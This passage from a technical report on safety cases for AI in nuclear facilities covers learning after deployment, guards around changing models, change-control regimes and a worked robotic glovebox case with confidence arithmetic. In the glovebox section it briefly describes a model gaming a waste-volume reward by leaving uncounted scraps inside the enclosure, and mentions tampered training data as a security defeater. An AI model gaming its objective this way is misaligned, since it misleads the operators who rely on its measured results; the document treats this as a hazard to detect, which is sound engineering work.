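- **Shared causes**: If a mislabelled data source affects every update, the updates aren't independent. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the whole learning procedure is faulty and otherwise every update is fine. The chance of unbroken compliance then stays at 99% after any number of updates, but in the bad case every cart could be affected.
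- **Gradual erosion**: Each update might make the cart detect people slightly later and add 1 centimetre to its stopping distance. A test that compares each version only with the one before might pass them all. The cart has a margin of 15 centimetres, so the sixteenth update breaks R. Testers should therefore compare each version with R and with V₀ as well.
- **Repair**: If the site finds and reverses every bad update before the next one, the chance that the cart complies after any particular update is 99%, however many came before. This greatly reduces the risk, but it doesn't rescue CF1, which allows no lapses.
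- **Benefits**: An update can also restore compliance that a change in the corridor had destroyed.

A guard could also keep the whole cart within R even when an update makes the model worse. The 1% would then apply to the model, not to the whole cart.

### The advice to lock the algorithm

The 2023 sandbox advised locking down AI algorithms, which leaves little room for learning after deployment. ONR and the Environment Agency reported that deep, continuously learning systems could serve as a "non-safety aid" but were unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation. A learning system might therefore suggest a more efficient order for moving drums, if every order it could suggest was safe, but it shouldn't decide when to brake.

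The regulators also thought that self-learning systems might challenge their guidance on two nuclear site licence conditions and the corresponding conditions in environmental permits for radioactive substances:

| Subject | Nuclear site licence | Environmental permit |
|---|---|---|
| Modification or experiment on existing plant | Condition 22 | Condition 4.3.5 |
| Operating instructions | Condition 24 | Condition 1.1.1a |

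Licence Condition 22 requires the licensee to control modifications that may affect safety and classify them by safety significance. If each parameter update counts as a modification, a cart that keeps learning could make thousands a year, and nobody could classify and justify them one by one. If the updates don't count because the learning was part of the approved design, the cart's behaviour could change completely without any modification on record. The condition also covers experiments. Some learning systems improve by trying an unfamiliar action and measuring the result, which on a nuclear site looks very much like an experiment on the plant.

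Licence Condition 24 requires staff to follow written instructions when carrying out operations that may affect safety. Suppose an instruction tells workers to step back when the cart sounds its tone, because the cart then waits three seconds before moving. If the cart learns to wait only one second because that gets more drums delivered, the instruction becomes dangerous even though nobody has edited it.

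Later work has only partly eased these worries. A review for the Environment Agency in May 2024 found no significant problems with its permit conditions, although some of the principles behind them might need minor amendments for clarity. According to ONR, that review covered digital and robotic innovation in general, so it is weak evidence about self-learning systems. ONR's 2026 sandbox found no fundamental conflict between its two use cases and existing regulation, but both used models that developers train offline for a single task.

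Adelard's 2026 position is close to the sandbox's. Adelard would limit continuous learning to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI. It also lists the risk from changes to AI systems over time among its research priorities, so its advice could become less strict if better methods appear.

### Fixed limits around a changing model

One way to permit learning is to confine it to a part of the system that can't cause harm. Diemert and Weber give the example of a water heater that becomes hazardous if the outflowing water stays above 90°C for more than two seconds. In one version, a separate monitor measures the temperature and, if it goes too high, closes a valve and cuts the power within those two seconds. The heater's controller can then learn freely. The safety case has to show that the monitor is reliable and that the learning can't interfere with it. Diemert and Weber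 would probably choose this design for a real heater.

This makes the inductive step much easier, because it no longer depends on what the model learns. If the guard keeps the system within R for every possible output, and no update can alter the guard, then every update preserves compliance.

Limits on the output can work in the same way. Suppose the cart learns a cruising speed between 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second, and a mechanical limiter prevents it from going faster. Its stopping distance always rises with speed, so if it stops in time at 0.5 metres per second, it also stops in time at any lower speed. One calculation therefore covers every speed it could learn. Adelard gives similar examples, such as a valve that physically can't open beyond a certain flow.

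For systems that change too often for ordinary change control, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring, with permitted regions for the parameters. This is practical for a heater controller with three adjustable numbers, because engineers can analyse the whole region in advance. It is much less useful for a large neural network. In the toy model, changing one weight by only 0.15 made the system stop detecting the kneeling worker.

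Learning can also increase how often the guard has to act. If the cart learns to maximise deliveries, it may brake later, so the range finder has to stop it more often. At 12,000 encounters a year across the fleet, 2 guard stops per 1,000 encounters means 24 demands on the guard a year. A guard that fails once in 1,000 demands would then fail about once in 40 years. If learning raised the rate to 50 stops per 1,000 encounters, the guard would fail about once every 20 months. A case that relies on the guard being rarely needed does not allow for this increase, unlike one that assumes the model always fails.

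### Learning offline and releasing through a gate

The site can separate learning from operation. The carts send their images to a computer where a copy of the model keeps learning, while the model in each cart stays frozen. Engineers periodically test the latest copy and release it through ordinary change control. The assurance case then has to cover only these occasional releases, even if the copy learns continuously.

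The gate limits how quickly the carts can adapt. If each release needs the full 500 trials, which take six weeks, the site can manage at most eight releases a year. ONR's proportionate approach to retesting helps little here, because Adelard expects that any change to the training inputs will probably require the model to be completely revalidated. Shortening the trials is therefore hardest to justify for changes produced by learning.

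The supply of fresh test data can be an even tighter limit. A weld-inspection system that had to pass a new 29-defect test every quarter would need 116 unused defects a year. If one weld in 1,000 has such a defect, collecting them would take about 116,000 films.

Diemert and Weber describe a version of the heater that automatically checks updates to the neural network controlling its heating. The heater's own software proposes new networks, tests each one in a set of simulated scenarios, installs it if it passes and adds the results to the safety case. The software also records how long the water stays within 5% of the hazardous limit. If the total exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller.

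The inductive step then depends on the simulations. If 10% of proposed networks are unsafe and the simulations catch 90% of those, about 1.1% of the installed networks will be unsafe, slightly worse than the 1% in the earlier calculation. Diemert and Weber accept that uncertainty remains and borrow an approach proposed for self-driving cars, in which developers do rigorous but imperfect work before release and then watch safety indicators closely. That approach may be reasonable for a product with a good fail-safe, but it would be hard to reconcile with a nuclear site's duty to justify modifications before making them.

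### Changes approved in advance

Engineers can also approve a set of changes before the system enters service. In the strictest form, they list every option. Diemert and Weber's heater might have ten controller settings, each of which the engineers have shown to be safe in all the conditions the heater will meet. Any later version will use one of these settings, so it will comply.

Some options may be safe only in certain conditions. One of the heater's settings is very aggressive and suits fast-flowing water below 2°C. After measuring its water supply for an extended period and confirming that the water is consistently cold and fast, the heater switches to that setting and records the condition in its safety case. The case must also show that the heater will remain safe if the supply later becomes warmer, or that such a change is sufficiently unlikely.

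Nobody can list every possible set of weights for a neural network. Regulators of other products have instead begun to approve kinds of change and the method for testing them.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its version a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new submission, though a change outside the plan may need one.

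For example, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The plan could require the software to detect at least 95% of strokes on a fresh set of scans from each new model. If an update detected only 93%, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, manufacturers should state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will receive the same update. It therefore allows for devices that adapt differently at each hospital, though the manufacturer has to explain how it would test them.

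Under such a plan, the FDA judges beforehand whether the protocol is good enough to screen out bad updates, instead of examining each updated model. This is sensible for narrow, foreseeable changes, but a protocol can become outdated, and a weak test approved once could let through many bad updates.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, and a new one after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

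A provider can't determine a system's future parameters, because they depend on future data, but it can limit, for example, which functions may change and how far performance may move. The rule is therefore most useful to providers that have already bounded the learning, and it doesn't make an unbounded system easier to justify. The Act separately requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation. The cart that learns from its own range finder has a similar problem.

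The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. There is little practical experience of the rule on learning systems so far.

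Neither regime governs a cart on a British nuclear site, but a licensee could borrow the idea in its own arrangements for modifications. It might define one class of update, such as adding new colours of overalls to the training data, and agree the tests and limits for that class beforehand. It would still have to run the tests on every update.

### When freezing is the greater risk

A model's environment can change after its parameters are locked. Diemert and Weber describe a delivery robot that must detect the edges of pavements. If the city paints some edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones, the robot might stop recognising them. With its parameters locked, the robot would keep making this mistake until someone updated it.

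Adelard considers AI systems more susceptible than conventional software to gradual changes of this kind. Developers can prepare a frozen model by training it on a wider range of conditions, but this may make it less accurate in the most common ones. Adelard also notes that further training on operating data may make failures on unfamiliar inputs less likely.

Suppose changes in the corridor give a frozen model a 2% chance each week of no longer complying. Weekly learning removes that risk, but each update has a 1% chance of breaking compliance. The chance that the model complies throughout 60 weeks is about 30% if it is frozen and 55% if it learns. Learning is better in this example, but no regulator would accept either probability as support for CF1.

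If the site can detect trouble and stop, a cart with a frozen model can be safer than either a cart that keeps learning or a frozen one that keeps driving. The cart would park itself when the lighting changes and wait for engineers to approve a new model. The site would miss some deliveries, and workers would handle more drums by hand. For most nuclear uses, a frozen model with good monitoring and a reasonably quick route to an approved update is probably the best choice.

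The 2023 sandbox participants also liked the idea that a system could improve with use. They suggested setting a bounded starting position and claiming that performance would rise from there. A licensee could use this to argue for the benefits of AI, but average performance could rise even as the system got worse at detecting kneeling workers.

The case for continuous learning is strongest where conditions change faster than people can approve updates and where stopping the system is dangerous. An AI system that cools a tank of radioactive liquid might be one example, since it couldn't switch off the cooling and wait six weeks for an update to be approved. But the lack of a safe stop also makes a guard harder to design, so the systems that would benefit most from learning in service are among the hardest to justify.

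## The full argument applied to a robotic glovebox

The sandbox's glovebox would process highly radioactive material that technicians now handle themselves in slow, labour-intensive work. ONR and the Environment Agency name two main hazards: a leak of material into the surroundings, which would also create a large amount of radioactive waste, and harm to the operator.

Participants first defined the application as using AI in real time to optimise the robot's movements. At the sprint workshop they decided this was too vague, and too simple to teach them much, so they rewrote it around two modes. In the teleoperated mode, the AI system makes a person's controls resist dangerous movements. In the autonomous mode, it carries out a whole mission under remote supervision. The arms may hold tools in either mode.

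The participants hoped for lower radiation doses, less waste, round-the-clock operation, more consistent work than people can manage, and a system that would get faster over time. Because they recommended locking the algorithms, any increase in speed would have to come from approved updates.

They also raised the possibility of criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. A robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or it might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain. Gearbox oil, for example, contains hydrogen, a good moderator. A hazard analysis copied from the manual process could easily miss these risks.

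### Containment that survives the arm's worst fault

Participants thought the key change needed to justify autonomous operation would be to replace the ordinary glovebox with a containment that withstands every force engineers can postulate from a fault in the arm.

Suppose an arm can push steadily with a force F of 600 newtons, about the weight of a 60-kilogram person. In a fault it might also hit the wall at speed. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the spring has to absorb the energy of the moving arm plus the work that the motor does as it keeps pushing. At the greatest compression x, for an arm with moving mass m and speed v:

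½kx² = ½mv² + Fx

The peak force, kx, is therefore F + √(F² + kmv²). With a moving mass of 20 kilograms and a stiffness of 200,000 newtons per metre, it is 1,381 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 2,688 newtons at 1 metre per second.

If the wall breaks at 1,500 newtons, the material stays inside only if something keeps the arm slow near the wall. If the trained model is used to limit the arm's speed, the licensee has to show that no camera image will make the model drive the arm into the wall at full speed. The licensee can't show this under the regulators' rule that a consequential AI component fails with probability 1.

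Now suppose the wall withstands 4,000 newtons and the arm can't exceed 1 metre per second in any fault. The wall then holds whatever the model does. The licensee still has a lot to prove, but its claims are now about steel, seals and motors, which engineers can check with calculations and load tests.

Participants also considered reducing the arm's force or designing the enclosure so that the arm can't hit its walls. A mechanical governor that limited the arm to 0.25 metres per second would protect even the weaker wall, though with only about 120 newtons to spare.

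The containment is only as strong as its weakest part. An arm could tear the rubber gloves built into an ordinary glovebox. A cutting tool can pierce a panel with much less force than a blunt elbow, so the engineers have to repeat the calculation for each tool. Strong walls also don't prevent the arms from dropping a sample, spreading dust inside the enclosure or gathering too much fissile material in one place.

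This solution suits a new plant better than an old one. AtkinsRéalis' *RrOBO* (2025) reports the first use of a robotic arm in an active glovebox at Sellafield, which has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some of them 60 years old. Engineers controlled the arm remotely in two existing gloveboxes, and the containment stayed intact. This is good evidence that people can do precise work with such an arm, but it does not show that the old walls would survive the arm's worst fault. For autonomous work in an old glovebox, the licensee would probably have to limit the arm rather than rely on the walls.

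### From C1 to individual requirements

For a worked case, let S be the enclosure, its two arms, the cameras and lamps, a frozen model, the controller, and the people who supervise and maintain them. S works in autonomous mode. The top of the argument then reads:

- **C1**: The robotic glovebox is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - **C1.1**: The glovebox meets requirements R.
    - **CD1**: It meets R on the day it enters service.
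    - **CF1**: It meets R from that day until the end of its disposal.
  - **SR1** (side-claim): Any glovebox that meets R while doing this task in this building is acceptable throughout that time.
    - **CR1**: R is sufficiently defined, according to a hazard analysis for autonomous mode and a comparison with manual work and ordinary automation.

A real R would contain many more requirements than the seven here. Two of the seven come from a safety case for a similar glovebox, described in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024). Others develop findings from the sandbox. All the figures, side-claims, evidence and defeaters are illustrative. Each side-claim explains why meeting the requirement controls the hazard, so it supports SR1, while the evidence supports C1.1.

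The safety requirements might be:

| | Distance from the frame | Containment strength | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A travelling arm keeps a safe distance from its mounting frame. | The containment withstands the greatest force an arm can exert in any fault. | After a fault, the arms automatically enter a safe state that lasts at least 60 minutes. |
| Origin | Published safety case | Sandbox finding | Sandbox finding, with an invented time |
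| Side-claim | At this distance, the arm can't damage the frame and breach the containment. | The arms can breach the containment only by force. | The supervisor can make an informed decision within 60 minutes. |
| Evidence for CD1 | Tests of a non-AI program that checks each movement | Calculations, and load tests on a spare panel with every tool | Deliberate faults at each stage of a mission, and timed exercises |
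| Evidence for CF1 | Monthly measurements of positioning error | Inspections of walls and seals, and a new calculation before any change of motor or tool | Repeated exercises and tests of backup power |
| Defeater | The installers mounted the frame 3 centimetres from its position on the program's map. | An arm can open a transfer port without forcing it. | The fault also disables the cameras. |

The program in the left-hand column follows a suggestion from the sandbox. Participants wanted engineers to break tasks into simple movements and have a non-AI system confirm them one vector at a time, instead of relying on a system that tracks the arm's overall position. A vector here is a single movement with a direction and a length. Before the arm starts a movement, the program could reject it if it would cross the frame.

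Participants thought a licensee might use the arm's record in other industries to support a claim of only modest reliability for the arm itself. That record covers motors and joints, but not a newly trained model. Ten thousand hours of successful operation in a car factory also cannot replace the independent assessment, which Anderson and Dennis (2023) describe as applying to the final software in its target hardware.

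The security requirements are both illustrations, though the one on model files reflects ONR's 2026 call for secure and traceable updates:

| | Approved models | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The controller runs only model files that the site has approved. | No command sent over the network can raise the arms' force or speed limits. |
| Side-claim | An attacker needs to replace the file to make the model dangerous. | These limits keep the worst fault force below the strength of the containment, whoever controls the arms. |
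| Evidence for CD1 | Attempts to load altered files, all of which the controller rejects | Inspection of the hardware that sets the limits, and a trial attack |
| Evidence for CF1 | Update records, and a dated plan to replace the signing keys | Checks of the locked cabinet after every maintenance visit |
| Defeater | Someone tampered with the training data before the site approved the model. | A maintenance engineer with a key changes the limits. |

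The structural argument holds whatever the model does, but it relies on security to stop anyone from changing the fixed limits in the motor settings. If an attacker could raise the arm's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, the peak force would be 4,645 newtons, and the wall, which can withstand 4,000 newtons, would break.

Mulvana and colleagues wrote their other requirement for a safety case, but it is also useful for the environmental case because one of the consequences it addresses is the spread of contamination inside the glovebox.

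| | Correct tool | Waste volume |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An arm grasping a radioactive object has the correct gripper or tool attached. | The glovebox produces no more than 12 litres of solid waste per 100 samples. |
| Origin | Published safety case | Illustration, based on the sandbox's idea of a waste monitor |
| Side-claim | The correct tool neither damages the object nor spreads avoidable contamination. | Twelve litres is consistent with BAT, and volume is a fair measure of the environmental effect. |
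| Evidence for CD1 | Trials of every pairing of tool and object, including wrong ones that the system has to refuse | Measurements from commissioning runs |
| Evidence for CF1 | Checks for wear, and new trials for each new kind of object | Monthly trends in the volume and radioactivity of the waste |
| Defeater | The model misidentifies the object and selects a tool to match the mistake. | The arms leave scraps inside the enclosure, where nobody counts them. |

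The uncounted scraps relate to a worry on the sprint workshop's board that the AI might optimise its stated objective with unintended consequences. If developers reward a model for sending out little waste, it can score well by leaving scraps on the enclosure floor. The site could catch this by weighing everything that enters and leaves. If 40 kilograms go in and 38 come out as product and waste, 2 kilograms are still inside. Participants also suggested that the dutyholder might qualify the output instead of the process, which here could mean inspecting every finished package.

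In teleoperated mode, the requirement on containment strength would stay the same, because the arm is just as strong. The safe state would need a new analysis, because the operator is already moving the arm when the fault occurs and might push against the controls as the arm stops.

### Handing control to a person

The deep-dive discussion of human and AI co-working concluded that the system still needs people to design, configure and install it, but that a person should need to operate it only if the AI fails. The system should then enter its safe state and indicate the fault clearly, so that the person can decide whether it needs reassessment, recovery or maintenance.

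The right safe state depends on what the arms are doing. Cutting the power stops a saw, but it might open a gripper and drop a sample. The licensee therefore needs to define a safe state for each stage of the mission, and the switch to it can't depend on the component that has failed.

Suppose the slowest supervisor in the timed exercises needs 25 minutes to understand a fault and choose a response. Sixty minutes should then be ample for one glovebox, but if one person supervises four at night and a dip in the power supply stops them all, working through them could take 100 minutes. The exercises have to reproduce the staffing the site will use, particularly if round-the-clock operation is one of the reasons for buying the robots. ONR lists fatigue, loss of attention and urgent handovers among the difficulties of human oversight.

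### Ageing motors, changed lighting and tests on site

Participants recommended monitoring for drift as motors age, partly to make sure the AI system isn't "inadvertently defeating" safety and environmental protection. A worn motor may position the arm less accurately, which could bring it closer to the frame than the required distance. A worn motor usually doesn't push harder, so the containment argument may be unaffected.

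Replacing the motor can be more dangerous for that argument. If the original is no longer sold and the new one pushes with 900 newtons and reaches 1.5 metres per second, the peak force rises to 4,032 newtons. That is more than the 4,000-newton wall can withstand, even though the arm may work better than before. Whoever orders spare parts needs to know that the safety case depends on the motor's limited force and speed.

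The glovebox also needs a way to replace cameras and other components that safety or environmental protection relies on. If staff have to open the containment to reach a camera, the containment's strength offers no protection while it is open.

Changes in lighting or temperature affect the model more than they affect the walls. A model that found every sample under the factory's lamps might miss some on site because of reflections from the thick windows, so participants wanted some tests moved to the site. Other tests belong at the factory. Driving an arm into the wall of an active glovebox to see whether it holds would be unsafe, so engineers would break a spare panel at the factory instead. They would test the model's vision on site, first with harmless dummy samples.

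### The published safety case and the SACE process

Mulvana and colleagues wrote their case for RAICo, a robotics and AI collaboration that includes the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and Sellafield Ltd. They offered the case to ONR's sandbox as an example. They started from a real glovebox with two robot arms and imagined adding an AI system that would use cameras to find a radioactive sample and decide how to take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging.

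They followed SACE, a process from the University of York for systems that make decisions without direct human control. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out its eight stages in the latest edition:

1. Define the operating context, meaning the system's tasks and the conditions in which it performs them.
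2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Write requirements for safe operation.
4. Translate these into requirements for each part.
5. Justify the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures that the design introduces.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the system.

The search for hazardous scenarios starts from decisions. For each one, engineers compare the real state of the world with the state that the system has inferred, and ask what each available action would lead to. For an arm approaching its mounting frame, the analysis might begin like this:

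| Is the frame in the way? | What the system has inferred | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Path blocked | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | Path clear | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | Path blocked | Stop | Safe, if the arm can hold its load |
| No | Path blocked | Stop | Delay |

In the top row, the cameras and model work perfectly, but the arm still hits the frame because the system makes a bad decision. Engineers who looked only for misread images would miss this. The published requirement to keep a safe distance covers both collisions.

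Mulvana and colleagues note that this requirement could lead to further requirements on the vision system. That would make the safety case depend on evidence about the model again. They prefer preventing an accident to limiting its damage, in line with ONR's principles, but a licensee that assumes the AI fails would still want the strong wall.

SACE's top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument divides into safety within the defined operating context and safety outside it, a distinction the time split leaves implicit. If a lamp fails on the glovebox's first day, CD1 covers the failure only if someone wrote a requirement for it. A SACE case, however, must address how the system detects that it is leaving its intended conditions and what it does next.

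Recognising the boundary can itself be difficult. If the arms stop when the light falls below 300 lux and restart when it rises above 300, a flickering lamp could make them stop and start repeatedly with a sample in the gripper. A higher threshold for restarting, such as 350 lux, would help. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to check for this rapid switching, and for boundaries that the system recognises too late or not at all.

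CF1, in turn, covers things that SACE leaves out. Although SACE's top goal refers to the whole operational life, its guidance covers only assurance work done before deployment. Under SACE, developers should think ahead about operation and maintenance, but the process includes no activities for monitoring a worn motor or approving its replacement. SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. A licensee would need separate arguments for security and the environment.

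The two divisions fit together well. A licensee could divide CD1 and CF1 by operating context:

| | Within the intended conditions | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | The arms keep their distance from the frame under the installed lamps. | When a lamp fails, the arms stop and hold the sample. |
| In the future | They still keep their distance after a motor replacement. | The light sensor still detects a failed lamp after five years of radiation. |

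The bottom right-hand claim is easy to overlook with either structure alone, because the sensor does nothing visible until the lamp fails.

By February 2024 Mulvana and colleagues had completed the first two stages and estimated that the project was about 40% complete. They had cut its scope to four activities: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, classifying an object and preparing to cut a sample. They excluded the autonomous transfer of items out of the glovebox, which they knew was hazardous but considered beyond current technology. They relied on peer review to judge whether the decision analysis was complete, because SACE provided no systematic method. They listed fully autonomous interaction between the two arms as future work, and SACE has no specific guidance on several autonomous systems working together.

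The glovebox project team found that SACE has to begin before engineers choose the hardware, because the analysis shapes the design. But their project began with an existing glovebox, and they expect few nuclear systems to be designed from scratch. They estimated that the extra AI case would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance in the short term.

In many cases they concluded that pre-programmed movements could easily replace autonomous decisions. That should weigh heavily in any ALARP comparison. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* describes a plant with 50 automated gloveboxes that will repack more than 30,000 packages of plutonium. The gloveboxes have finished a 12-month test programme, and operation is planned for 2029. Repetitive repacking seems well suited to fixed programs. The case for AI is stronger in old gloveboxes,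 where loose pipes, cables and sharp objects make every job different.

### Later work on robotic gloveboxes

No finished version of the RAICo safety case appears to be public. Hume's *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) presented it as the first of its kind. UKAEA's *Robotic Glovebox Process Cell* (2024) announced a contract to design and build new RAICo equipment.

A team at the University of York has since studied a glovebox arm that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The team built a mock glovebox and a simulated copy in which the arm learns to identify, pick up and move objects (University of York, *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning*, 2025). The resulting safety requirements include placing objects correctly and preserving the integrity of the glovebox (Imrie and Stefanakos, *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*,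 2025).

Their analysis makes the autonomous system responsible for all of safety and assumes no manual correction. This is a good way to find out what the AI would have to do, but the sandbox takes nearly the opposite approach, dividing responsibility among walls, non-AI checks and a supervisor. A licensee that has to assume the AI fails couldn't rely on requirements for the AI alone.

The team also needs evidence that its simulator is accurate enough, including its physics and its match with the real workspace. For the physical tests, the team built a makeshift glass wall that can interfere with the cameras' view, which is a sensible way to look for the reflections a real glovebox might produce. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) later presented an adapted assurance method but demonstrated it on a wheeled vehicle, so its value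 for a glovebox is still untested.

Teleoperation is closer to routine use. The Tomorrow's World Today article *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants* describes trials at the Oldbury nuclear site in which operators feel resistance when a remote arm grips an object. The sandbox's teleoperated mode would go further, because its AI would have to predict a collision and make the controls resist before the arm touched anything.

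## How much confidence the argument deserves

Each requirement for the glovebox came with a defeater, a stated reason to doubt part of the argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) traces the idea to the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished rebutting defeaters, which attack a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the step that leads to it. Assurance researchers later added undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence.

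Suppose engineers argue that the glovebox wall is strong enough because a spare panel withstood 4,000 newtons. "The installed wall has a crack" rebuts their claim. "The installed wall has a hole for a cable, and the spare panel had none" undercuts the inference from the test to the claim, because the wall may still be strong enough but the test no longer shows it. "The load gauge reads 20% too high" undermines the test result. The response depends on the doubt, since engineers would replace a cracked wall but repeat the test if the gauge was faulty.

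### Recording and answering a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a prototype based on Adelard's software handles defeaters. Each defeater is a red oval that can point to any part of the diagram. While a defeater is open, the software marks the claim it affects as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, up to C1. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the claim is normally still marked unsupported rather than false, because a claim can be true even when one argument for it fails.

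If a defeater is right, the people writing the case have to change the argument or the system. If it is a false alarm, they refute it, often with a second defeater aimed at the first. They can also accept a small remaining risk as a residual doubt and record why. Settled defeaters can stay in the case as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same worry finds the answer.

Here is an illustrative defeater for each of the main claims about the glovebox:

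| | SR1 | CD1 | CF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeater | The arms can stack samples closely enough to start a chain reaction while meeting all seven requirements. | The load test used an intact panel, but the installed wall has a hole for a cable. | Seals may wear faster than records from manual gloveboxes suggest, because the robot works day and night. |
| Kind | Rebuts SR1, and so undercuts the step from C1.1 to C1 | Undercuts the step from the test to the installed wall | Undercuts the step from old records to future wear |
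| Investigation | A criticality analysis confirms the danger. | Factory records show the same hole in the spare panel. | Wear tests reduce the doubt but can't reproduce ten years of service. |
| Response | Add a requirement for racks that keep samples apart, and defend SR1 again. | Record the refutation and keep the test result. | Accept a residual doubt, and inspect the seals monthly. |

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to keep searching for defeaters until the case is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. This is a good goal, but it gives authors no way to tell when they have reached it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that some of the 19 practitioners interviewed complained that the search has no clear stopping rule.

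Some researchers propose counting how many of a case's defeaters its authors have resolved. By that measure, 45 out of 50 looks better than 8 out of 10. But authors can inflate the count by rewording ordinary claims as easy defeaters. The count also doesn't reflect how serious each defeater is, and one of the five left unresolved might be the chain reaction.

### Soundness before probability

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound, meaning that each conclusion follows from the claims below it and there is good reason to accept those claims. This is a yes-or-no judgement. If SR1 still has an open defeater that nobody has accepted as a residual doubt, the argument is not sound, and it is too early to calculate confidence in C1.

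The confidence an argument deserves depends partly on how much its evidence adds to what people already believed. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a wall is strong enough. If a strong wall would pass an easy load test 99% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time, passing raises their confidence only to about 91%. If a strong wall would pass a harsher test 95% of the time and a weak one only 5%, passing that test raises their confidence to 99.4%.

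One measure Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is the logarithm of the ratio between those two chances of passing. The ratio is 1.1 for the easy test and 19 for the harsh one. They accept reviewers applying the idea informally. The idea is useful for checking AI test results, because a test set that closely resembles the training data may be an easy test, which good and bad models both pass.

Probabilities are assigned only after a case has been judged sound. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence and, by varying the inventors' own examples, showed that all 12 could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods failed because they measured soundness and confidence together. The explanation is reasonable, but Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their own method on the same examples.

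Reviewers then assess each residual doubt by the risk it poses. Authors must remove or reduce any significant doubt. Minor doubts are harmless individually but can add up, so ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not. Negligible doubts are harmless even in large numbers.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the licensee has a sound case, with a 2% doubt about SR1, 3% about CD1 and 5% about CF1. If all three claims are true, C1 is true. C1 can therefore be false only if at least one of them is false:

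P(C1 is false) ≤ P(SR1, CD1 or CF1 is false) ≤ 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10

Confidence in C1 is at least 90%, however the doubts are related. Adding them counts any overlap more than once, so the sum can overstate the total doubt but not understate it. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90.3%. If they overlap completely, so that CF1 is false whenever either of the others is, the chance is 95%.

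The 90% minimum also depends on certainty that the two periods cover the system's whole life. A 1% doubt about that would reduce the minimum to 89%.

The sum is most useful for deciding where to work next. Halving the doubt about CF1 would raise the minimum by 2.5 percentage points, more than removing all doubt about SR1 would.

The minimum confidence in a case falls quickly as the case becomes more detailed. Each of the glovebox's seven requirements needs a reason why it controls the hazard, evidence that it is met at the start, and evidence that it will be met in the future, which makes 21 claims. With a 1% doubt about each claim, the minimum confidence is 79%. To guarantee 90%, the average doubt per claim could be no more than about 0.48%.

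*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with a fragment of the cyber template, which needs 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components to reach 95% overall. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an argument has four levels, and each step has three lower claims and a side-claim. With 99% confidence in each item at the bottom, confidence in the top claim is only 7%.

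Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such figures are probably too pessimistic. Aircraft control systems, for example, have backups and correct many small errors within moments. A longer argument can also deserve more confidence if its smaller steps are easier to justify. Still, readers can't tell from a low total alone whether a case is weak or just long.

Nor does 90% confidence in C1 mean a 10% chance of an accident. If C1 is false, the system might be slightly over an acceptable risk or extremely dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby connect confidence with failure by a simplified formula:

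P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if the system has a dangerous fault) × P(it has one)

Suppose the argument gives 90% confidence that a guard has no dangerous fault, and testing supports a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100 demands if it does have one. The overall chance of failure is then at most 1 in 1,000 per demand. Supporting that figure by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 successes in a row. With the argument, about 300 are enough, but only if the 90% confidence is justified.

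### A 5% doubt about the future

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster has been right 19 times out of 20, and that record is a good guide to future forecasts, 95% confidence in the next forecast is reasonable. A comparable record for CF1 would require following many similar gloveboxes, each with a similar case, until disposal. No such record exists for AI-controlled gloveboxes.

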